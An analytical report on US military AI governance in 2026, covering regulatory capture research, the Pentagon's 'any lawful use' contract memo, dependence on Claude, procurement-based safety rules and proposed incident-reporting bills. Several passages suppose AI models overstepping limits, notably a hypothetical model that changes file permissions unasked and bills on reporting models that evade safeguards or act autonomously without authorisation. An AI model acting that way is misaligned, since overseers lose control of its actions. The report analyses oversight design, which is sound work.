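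Carpenter and Moss think aviation is probably the American case that comes closest to full proof of regulatory capture. The now-defunct Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could enter the market, and officials told Congress in 1975 that agencies of this kind tended to favour the companies they regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss say, evidence that the airlines caused the policy is hard to find.

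Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak when the public is still better off with the rules than without them, and strong when the public would gain from scrapping or replacing them. Capture can add rules that keep rivals out, such as an expensive certification process that might protect prime contractors from start-ups. It can also weaken rules that cost firms money, as an unjustified exemption from testing would, and Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. Officials may also absorb an industry's assumptions through long contact with it, but Carpenter and Moss ask for the same proof of deliberate effort before calling that capture.

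People with different aims use the idea of regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the risk of capture as a reason not to have a central government regulator for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to capture instead. Carpenter and Moss think people are too quick to conclude that captured regulation should be abolished, because a weakly captured rule can still do more good than harm.

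Deliberate influence is especially hard to prove in military AI, where the government is both customer and rule-maker. Commanders may want fewer restrictions for their own reasons. For example, the drafts that asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals suggest pressure from the buyer. A supplier may therefore welcome a looser rule that it did little to obtain.

Khlaaf and Myers West meet the first requirement well by defining the public interest as thresholds that public bodies set and engineers can verify. They have some evidence for the second. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, chose tests of broad capability over the traditional military process, and its successor was a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and Myers West offer much less evidence for the third requirement, that suppliers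 caused these choices. The same three requirements apply to the evidence below on advisory seats, standards, testing, research money and lobbying.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, made an early attempt to study capture in AI policy systematically. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts, among them current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. These were the six most common answers:

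| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate towards some risks and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories in ways that affect what they study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives and engineers |
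| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Most interviewees feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to text and image generators let military and surveillance uses go ignored. A think-tank expert predicted that movement of staff between government and AI companies could reach the scale already seen in the defence sector.

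Yet most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it is to state a single public interest. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they asked about general-purpose AI rather than military purchasing. Their counts record what the experts worried about but don't measure how much each channel changed policy.

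In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to disregarding existing laws, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits. About half the articles also contained an argument used to justify the behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and then by appeals to the national interest, including the "AI race". The reasoning that troubles Khlaaf and Myers West appears to be common outside defence too.

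Two people read each article, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. In one case, a reader labelled a partnership between Mistral, a French AI developer, and Helsing, a German defence start-up, as economic coercion of a government. The other reader disagreed, and the team later dropped the label. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether any of these tactics affected regulation. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a count of tactics is evidence that industry acted but does not establish whether it affected policy.

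Another theory is that companies gain control by supplying more technical information than officials can get elsewhere. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of it on 2,664 comments sent to 40 federal consultations on AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control over what regulators know.

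Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to their associations. But citations are an imperfect measure of useful knowledge. GE Aerospace's warning about artificial images of defects, for example, would be useful even without citations. Public comments also provide no evidence about private meetings, where companies may have a much larger advantage.

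### Replies to the critics

One could object that the methods Khlaaf and Myers West defend do not cover misuse or loss of human control. They answer that misuse is not new, since governments have long had to deal with nuclear proliferation and computer crime. They also accept that safety engineering can improve tests of a model's capabilities, and Khlaaf helped write a hazard analysis for code-writing models in 2022. But they reject using a general capability test in place of evidence about a specific military task.

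This is a fair answer on misuse. A military buyer needs to know both whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon and whether it will misidentify a vehicle, and a good result on one is little evidence about the other. Their answer on loss of control is weaker. They call such dangers speculative and say nobody can verify claims about them. But nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened, and the lack of a record was a reason to study them more carefully.

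Officials also often lack the knowledge to write or enforce technical rules alone. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, began asking vendors to complete worksheets on matters such as how they prevented tampering with their models. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit reviewed the scheme a year later and found that vendors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check compliance and depended on vendors to monitor themselves.

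An agency in that position needs the suppliers' help but will struggle to notice when that help is self-serving. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials as witnesses. They gave Congress both useful expertise and points that suited the company. Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical knowledge in government and civil society, with independent funding, so that people other than the suppliers can tell the two apart. Starr's division of labour, in which suppliers estimate the risk and public bodies decide how much of it to accept, would also help.

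Finally, suppliers can take part in policymaking without capturing it. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. Northrop Grumman deliberately tried to influence a public document when it corrected NIST's draft definition of accuracy, but this was not capture, because the public probably gained from the correction. To prove capture, the critics need cases in which a supplier's intervention made a rule worse.

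## The case for leaving use to the military and buying faster

Khlaaf and Myers West worry that suppliers loosen safety rules, but in 2026 the Pentagon's leaders complained that a supplier was holding the armed forces to limits Congress had never passed. They wanted the government alone to decide how it uses the AI it buys, and they wanted to buy it much faster because they saw delay as a danger in its own right. Executives at Palantir and Anduril publicly agreed with them.

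### The January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026) made both ideas policy on January 9, in a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

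Such a clause leaves the law as the only limit on use. Suppose a developer forbids customers from letting its model select targets without a person's approval. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so the military could lawfully use the model in a way the developer prohibits. Under the clause, the developer would have no basis in the contract to object.

This changed recent practice, since the government had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company's contract in July 2025, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). According to a law firm's undated note on LexBlog, the new contract wording was not yet public, but the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies used a similar phrase, "lawful operational use". Civilian purchasing has moved the same way. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors*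 describes a draft clause that would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", without defining the term.

Hegseth's other main orders concern speed. He wants the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are government rules not set by an act of Congress. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes contracting, certification, test and evaluation, and the authorization to operate, a security approval software needs to run on a military network. Read literally, the waiver power extends to Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, because the directive is not a statute, though Hegseth does not mention it.

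He told officials to approach trade-offs "as if we were at war" and to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", a term AI researchers use for how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but none of reliability.

Three days later Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas and announced that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house site for AI models. According to the official report, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called the barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" and promised that the department would not use "AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

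### Who should answer for the use of force

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that a company makes a decision that belongs to elected government when it adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed." He told reporters that "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

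Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, went further, saying the government should tell him whom he can and can't sell to. He said any other position leads towards "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

This argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Someone who likes one company's ban on surveillance might be less pleased if another company refused to let its model help defend a particular ally. Company restrictions also create a practical difficulty. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey warned of a "patchwork" in which planners have to check an operation against five companies' different restrictions.

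Both Michael and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, want some safeguards on AI. Michael said that the military needs guardrails "tuned for military applications". *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he also said in June that companies must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of the models they release. Karp favours "wide license" for the Pentagon but limits on how domestic agencies use AI. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026), he told Mathews that Silicon Valley should form a consortium to set those limits itself. That is hard to reconcile with Luckey's principle, since companies would again be setting terms for an elected government.

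The main weakness in the democratic argument is that "lawful" may not rule out much. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael said that law and Pentagon policy already barred final targeting decisions without human involvement and mass surveillance of Americans. This overstates the policy on targeting, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike.

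On June 5, 2026, President Trump also ordered Hegseth to update the directive and review it every year, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. The clause could therefore come to permit more without a new contract or a vote in Congress.

The democratic argument supports legislation more clearly than it supports leaving the matter to the Pentagon. A Lawfare article making this case, cited in Albergotti (2026), *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, objected to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO" over terms that Congress should set. The Pentagon has also published very little about its May agreements, so voters have little basis for judging the terms.

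Luckey's comparison with control of foreign policy also goes too far. If a company declines a contract, the government can still buy from another supplier. The company gains real power over the government only if nobody else can supply what the military needs.

### What happens if a supplier withdraws

After the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its model, Claude, which was then the only model approved for classified work. Anthropic has called the question routine. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael says he feared what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next fight.

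A commander with minutes to act can't wait while a supplier considers whether its terms allow the action. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. Soon afterward, in the war with Iran, Central Command used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

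The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude is good evidence that it had become dependent on the model. Hegseth first set a six-month limit, ending August 27. An official memo in March moved the date to September 2, and another in April again allowed 180 days, Breaking Defense reported. Michael said senior leaders could have longer if an operation needed it. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

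The danger Michael described, that a supplier could cut off an operation, is plausible but has not happened so far. Claude stayed in use during the war with Iran, and the government gave the order to stop using it.

The "any lawful use" clause would not remove this danger either. It settles whether a supplier may object, but it can't prevent an outage or an update that makes a model worse at a task. Michael's remedy was to have several suppliers, and he wanted to offer them all identical terms because, he said, "I need redundancy". Redundancy would help with a refusal, an outage or a bad update, provided the military can switch suppliers.

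### Making models replaceable

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design meant to make switching models possible. It uses "decision sovereignty" to mean that the state keeps control of the rules, the choice of model and version, the records and the final approval of any action, even when a private company supplies the model.

They describe five ways for a supplier to influence military decisions without any formal authority:

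- It can build restrictions into the model or its terms of service.
- It can change how the model behaves through an update.
- It can threaten to withdraw access or raise the price.
- It can keep its customer from seeing why the model refused or altered an answer.
- It can become so convenient that staff adapt their own expectations to what its model will do.

These problems can arise without bad intentions. One proposed remedy is to put government-owned software between the supplier's model and the military decision. For example, if an analyst asked for a summary of overnight reports on enemy movements, the system would first label each report with its source and reliability. A commercial model would then write the summary in a standard format, so that another company's model could replace it without changes to the rest of the system.

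The government's software checks the result against its own rules. If the model refuses, fails or reports low confidence, the software sends the task to another model or a simpler fallback. A person reviews the summary, and only an authorised official can turn it into an order. The system records the model, its version, the request and any human changes, so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

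For any military system, Wei and Shu would ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Hegseth's memo contains part of the same idea, since he told programme managers to require documented, modular interfaces that let other companies connect their products "without prime contractor support".

The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tested it. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual, and they leave out the internal methods as trade secrets. They also say little about how much testing the replacements would need. Two models may mistranslate different words in the same intercepted message, so a good test result for one is weak evidence about the other. The military would have to test each replacement before needing it, and new versions every 30 days would require more testing.

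Ownership of the software that connects the model to the military matters just as much. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform through which the military used Claude, although public money paid for its development, according to Toh and Mullins. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews, meaning large language models. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reported that he also said Palantir's products would probably work with other companies' models in future. That would make Claude easier to replace, but not Palantir. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee important AI infrastructure, especially data systems, and to accept the upfront cost.

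If models really were replaceable, the Pentagon would have less need for an "any lawful use" clause, because a supplier could keep its restrictions and the military could give the work to another.

### The race with China

The argument from competition is that rivals will use military AI whatever the United States does. Karp told Mathews that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build these systems. Since he is sure they will, he wants the Pentagon to be free to decide how to use them. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said when the January strategy came out, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

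Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told reporters that working with the Pentagon was in the "national interest" (Semafor, *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’*, 2026). He also compared turning away from AI innovation with "turning our back on the atom in the 70s" (Bloomberg, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Talks Defense Tech Adoption*, 2026). Sankar and Karp's company gains from faster buying, but their claim about delay can be checked.

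GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that Cameron Stanley, head of the CDAO, said an authorization to operate can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date. *Outpaced*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that the first half of the software approval process takes the most time for new commercial suppliers. Reforms have barely changed that half. One service's approval is supposed to save the others from repeating the work, but this has happened less often than intended.

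That is a good case for fixing approvals, but weaker evidence that safeguards cause the delay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that such criticism misunderstands the Pentagon's human oversight and accountability rules, which staff use to guard against catastrophic risks. A second security review that repeats the first takes time without revealing anything new about a drone, whereas a trial under jamming takes time but shows whether the drone can cope.

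Being first may also matter less than it seems. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military advantage depends on how widely a force adopts a technology, and that operators bypass systems they don't trust. On that view, testing can speed up adoption. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August. Removing barriers had not been enough to keep the strategy on schedule, though this does not prove that the strategy failed.

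Hegseth's claim that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment is probably true for some tasks. If a model summarises maintenance reports and a mechanic checks them, its mistakes do little harm and delay wastes time. If it recommends targets, one mistake could kill a family, and another month of testing may be well worth it. Hegseth applied his claim to both kinds of task. *The 30-Day problem*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, points to an alternative in the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements by level of risk in advance so that low-risk systems can go into use quickly. The Act exempts military systems, but an army could use the same method.

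Karp's reasoning also leaves out a step. China's use of military AI is a reason for the United States to have it too, but that does not mean American forces gain by skipping a particular test, because an unreliable model can help an opponent.

### Testing as a "blocker"

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risks trading oversight for speed. She thinks testing, security approvals and contracting rules should be the starting point for any purchase, but that Hegseth treats them as obstacles a board can waive, which makes exceptions something to negotiate.

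She argues that the "any lawful use" clause makes this worse by moving responsibility for managing risk to the government. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the workforce that buys military technology, and the officials who remain have more discretion but less capacity to use it well. Hegseth also told them to favour models with "objectivity" without giving them a way to measure it.

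The best reply is that some of the old safeguards made no one safer. Kane and Chaudhry, who share many of Tillipman's concerns, say the barriers removed over the previous 18 months were "long overdue for removal". A two-year approval process can leave soldiers with an old model whose faults a newer version has already fixed. The board can't waive a statute, so Congress can protect any test it considers essential by writing it into law. Hegseth also ordered special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff for AI work.

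The Pentagon has since answered part of the complaint about objectivity. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance dated October 20 gives contracting staff templates for asking suppliers how their language models meet the administration's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. The templates may help an official compare models' answers to factual questions, but they do not provide a way to judge whether a model is reliable enough to help choose a target.

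Whether Tillipman or Hegseth is right about the board depends largely on whether it waives requirements such as realistic weapons trials or merely duplicate forms. Tillipman's point about capacity is harder to rebut. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon went from one frontier AI supplier on its most secret networks to eight without a matching increase in testing facilities, staff or legal support. Trump's June memo made assurance one of its four main aims but assigned no office or money to it.

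## The case for setting safety rules through military purchasing

In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered standard contract language that removes suppliers' limits on military use. A buyer can use the same contracting power to demand evidence that a system is safe. This requires no treaty or general AI law, because a company that wants the sale has to meet the terms. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* describes the Pentagon as the federal government's biggest technology buyer and notes that its contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems.

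The Pentagon has some room to make demands of AI firms. For a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at these firms. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, but preferred flexible, negotiated agreements to fixed requirements. Bowne counts the purchasing rules among the biggest obstacles to recruiting such firms. Each new safety requirement therefore risks deterring them, so the Pentagon has to pick the ones that matter.

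### From the first request to the final review

Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that purchasing is the point where governments can turn broad promises about military AI into duties for suppliers. They work at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for their project. They divide a typical purchase into six phases and give their most specific advice on the technical specification and the contract, but their argument also has consequences for the other phases.

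Suppose an army wants software that picks out enemy vehicles in drone footage. In the first phase, it assesses what it needs. Goussac and Boulanin want officials to ask at this point whether they need AI at all, whether another method, such as hiring more analysts, would be enough, and whether the army could use the system lawfully.

Next the army writes a technical specification, which has to turn principles such as "reliability" into requirements a tester can check. Goussac and Boulanin list acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test procedures. The army might require that the drone software mislabel no more than one bus in 10,000 as a troop carrier, in dust and rain as well as sunshine. If the army leaves out such a requirement, it may be hard to add later.

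In the third phase, the army looks for suppliers and invites bids. Companies that can read its expectations in advance can design for them from the start, which is cheaper than rebuilding a finished product. Talking to suppliers early can also show the army that it has misunderstood its own problem. Goussac and Boulanin warn, however, that industry can use these talks to shape the requirements.

The army then evaluates the bids and chooses one. It needs its own experts or trusted outside testers, because a supplier's assurance that the software works is not proof. In the fifth phase, the contract sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. It can also require the supplier to hand over the documents that military lawyers need.

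The last phase is a review of how the purchase went. With AI the phases overlap and repeat, because a supplier may retrain the software every few months. The army can't assume that last year's error rate still holds, so the contract has to provide for new tests.

Setting safety rules through military purchasing is more a proposal than a proven practice. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how governments apply their commitments when they speed up purchasing. Ukraine lets military units buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of it are public.

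American practice shows that safety rules set through military purchasing depend heavily on what the buyer wants. In 2022 the Pentagon planned standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what to do when a system could not meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. In 2026 Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language instead.

### Shaping a weapon before the legal review

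Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to review whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer argues that purchasing can influence how engineers design a weapon, something these reviews often can't do.

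Engineers choose a system's training data, software structure and operator controls early in development. If a reviewer later finds that the operator has no practical way to stop an attack, the company may have to redesign much of the system. An army can avoid this problem by asking for a stop control in its tender.

Purchasing rules can also cover products that a weapons review may miss. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol defines neither "new" nor "weapons, means and methods of warfare". Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether a review is required for a software update, or for a program that only translates intercepted calls. A purchase contract can require testing for both.

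Allenhöfer proposes dividing a tender's requirements into two groups. The first, compliance with the law of war, would be mandatory and expressed as verifiable criteria, and a product that failed would be disqualified. The second, qualities such as robustness and traceability, would earn points, giving companies that invested in them a better chance of winning.

The points system works only if safety is worth enough points. Imagine a tender that gives 50 points for price, 30 for early delivery and 20 for robustness. A company that skips its jamming trials might lose 15 points for robustness but gain 20 by being cheaper and faster, and so beat a more careful rival by five points. If the army made a successful jamming trial mandatory, the same bid would fail.

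Allenhöfer is the lead counsel of a defence technology company, so this is partly a supplier's view. Careful companies benefit when a buyer rewards care, because otherwise they bear costs their competitors avoid. She also wants contracts to oblige manufacturers to accept repeated legal reviews and make the changes reviewers require, which would be a real burden on her own industry.

### Britain's JSP 936

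Britain has made part of this approach compulsory. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on "dependable AI", requires "ambitious, safe and responsible practices" in every defence project that includes AI, as Goussac and Boulanin report. The directive applies much more broadly than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. For example, a British project that used AI to forecast demand for spare parts would fall under JSP 936.

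The duty applies to defence projects, so it is likely to reach suppliers through the requirements that project teams write into specifications and contracts. In response to the directive, each part of the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure it has suitable processes. In November 2025 the ministry also began a trial of its AI Model Arena, a common platform for comparing models' performance, reliability, robustness and security. Advai, a British AI company, helped develop it.

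The link between the directive and the purchase is the weak point. In 2024 the ministry adopted a new purchasing model with a limit of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. It favours putting a basic version into service quickly and improving it later. Goussac and Boulanin found that the model does not specify how to apply the ministry's commitments on responsible AI to a purchase. Much therefore depends on each project team, and a team with a deadline may ask for too little evidence.

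### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The American proposal is narrower and much more specific. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an 18-page bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The main deadlines are these:

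| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Certify that the information it has given is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report a national security incident, such as theft of model weights | 72 hours after discovering it |
| Report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour | Seven days after discovering that the issue is material |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. Companies would also have to tell the Pentagon who has access to the weights and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous actions".

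The sponsors give different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards using powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks stressed foreign theft and insider threats, which fits the bill's title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. This combination of reasons helps explain why Banks, a Republican who talks mainly about spying, sponsored a duty to report a model's behaviour, a central concern of frontier AI safety.

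A reporting requirement suits general-purpose models because the Pentagon doesn't have to predict every use or fault. But it is weaker than a safety standard, because a company could report each problem on time and still supply a model unfit for choosing targets.

The $100 million threshold could also cause disputes. OpenAI's 2025 award would meet it if measured by the contract's ceiling but not by the money initially committed, so the rules would have to specify which figure counts.

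It is unclear whether the annual defence bill (NDAA) included the proposal. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes a reporting requirement that Banks worked on in the bill. But the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its version lists no reporting duty for contractors among the AI provisions, though it does list a central store of incident reports.

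The subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a programme for tracking AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed an addition aimed at contractors, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It has no $100 million threshold, so it would cover many more companies, but it offers them only guidance on insider threats, which is explicitly voluntary.

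The defence bill was still unfinished in early November. Industry groups were asking lawmakers at the time to use it to renew a separate cybersecurity law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

### How a report would reach the Pentagon

Much military AI reaches its users through an integrator, a company that builds another firm's model into its own platform, as Palantir did with Claude. Suppose a developer tests a new version of such a model by asking it only to summarise some files, and finds that it sometimes also changes who can open them.

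Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill in June 2026, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which details how companies might report this news. It would require the Pentagon to put a reporting clause in its contracts for frontier models, covering "unauthorized autonomous action" that is materially concerning and that the company has not already disclosed.

The contractor would have seven days to send a first report to the undersecretary for research and engineering. The report would name the affected model, describe the possible effect on military missions and explain what the company had done about the problem. The Pentagon would pass the report to the contracting officer, the CDAO, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and several other offices. The Pentagon would have another seven days to notify the armed services committees, so lawmakers could learn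 of the problem two weeks after the developer did.

The first place this could fail is between the developer and the integrator. If the developer has no contract of its own with the Pentagon, its duties depend largely on its licence with the integrator. The June bill covers a company that "develops or provides" a frontier model to the department under a covered contract, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes a developer that sells only through an integrator. To be safe, the integrator would have to copy the reporting duty into the licence, because otherwise the developer might tell nobody. Even with that clause, if each company took its full seven days, the Pentagon would hear after 14 days and Congress after 21.

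The behaviour is also difficult to notice. The developer can study the model in its laboratory but may not be able to see what the model does on a classified network. The integrator may see a record of the changed permissions and assume an administrator changed them. The June bill would require adequate logs for the riskiest uses, which would help investigators but wouldn't guarantee that anyone read the logs in time.

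Someone must also decide that the behaviour matters. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, as Vincent describes it, the seven days begin when the company discovers that the issue is material. A company that took a month to decide this would push back its deadline by a month, and it has a commercial reason to delay. The June bill is stricter, because the period can also begin when the company discovers behaviour that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. But its exception for behaviour already disclosed could let a company give one broad warning at the start and report little afterwards.

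The wording of a reporting duty also matters. AI agents take many steps without a fresh prompt because their users want them to, so a duty to report every "unprompted" action could overwhelm officials with routine reports. "Unauthorized" is a better test, provided the contract states what the agent may do.

Finally, the warning has to reach the people using the model. The June bill does not list the military unit that runs the platform as a recipient, although the secretary can add others. Someone would need to know which platforms contain the faulty version and have the authority to switch it off. Officials would also need the skill to judge an incomplete report, which was already a problem when the Pentagon tried supplier worksheets in 2021.

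### "Regulation by contract"

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the growing American practice of governing military AI through individual deals "regulation by contract", and considers it flexible but deeply inadequate. Even a well-drafted clause binds only the parties who sign it, so one developer might agree to report its model's unauthorised actions while a competitor does not.

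The two sides also negotiate in private, without the public debate that a statute would receive. OpenAI changed the surveillance wording of its 2026 agreement after a public backlash, and its chief executive announced the change on social media. Tillipman doubts that rules made this way can last, because the parties can rewrite them whenever they become inconvenient.

Her other objection is that remedies come too late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute with the government usually has to keep working and claim compensation afterwards. Under an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the law that governs those disputes, a company has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to end the agreement, but by then the government has already used the system in the way the company objected to.

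This objection is strongest where a supplier tries to restrain the government, which is Tillipman's main subject. It applies less to a safety requirement that the Pentagon places on a supplier, because the stronger party then enforces it. She notes that the government can normally end a contract for its own convenience or order changes. But the threat of using these powers is weak if the military can't manage without the product, and the slow replacement of Claude suggests that this can happen.

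Her points about coverage and public debate apply whichever side the contract restrains. Officials can quietly add a safety requirement to one contract and drop it from the next. A buyer can also spread a looser rule as easily as a stricter one, and the government has already proposed language similar to "any lawful use" for civilian purchasing.

The usual reply is that Congress has not settled these questions, so without contract terms there would often be no specific rule. In the Lieber Institute article, Allenhöfer defends purchasing rules both as an interim measure until there is binding law and as a lasting source of detail that general law can't supply. For example, a statute is unlikely to specify how often a particular model of drone may misidentify a bus.

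Congress has taken some steps, however. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the defence act for fiscal 2026 includes physical security and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI systems and a framework for assessing models. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the act also requires the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to write template contract terms for AI, covering matters such as data rights and competition.

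Congress can combine legislation with military purchasing by passing a statute that sets what the Pentagon must require of its suppliers, as the Banks–Gillibrand bill would. Every contractor above the threshold would have the same duty, lawmakers would debate it in public, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. That would meet much of Tillipman's objection about coverage and debate, though only for companies that sell to the Pentagon.

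It would not decide what the government may do with AI, a question Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle. Gillibrand's June bill goes further toward settling it. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets and require a senior official's written approval before AI supports decisions about lethal strikes. The Senate committee's defence bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, so a future secretary could not abolish it alone.

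## Do seats on government safety bodies give suppliers influence?

Some companies that must meet the government's safety requirements also sit on the bodies that work out how to measure and manage AI risk. Traditional defence and aerospace manufacturers mostly belong to the broadest of these bodies, a research consortium with about 190 members. Frontier developers belong to it too, but they also have individual testing agreements with CAISI and, since September 2026, a safety accord with the White House. It is fairly easy to find out who sits on each body, but much harder to find out what they did there.

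### Joining the consortium

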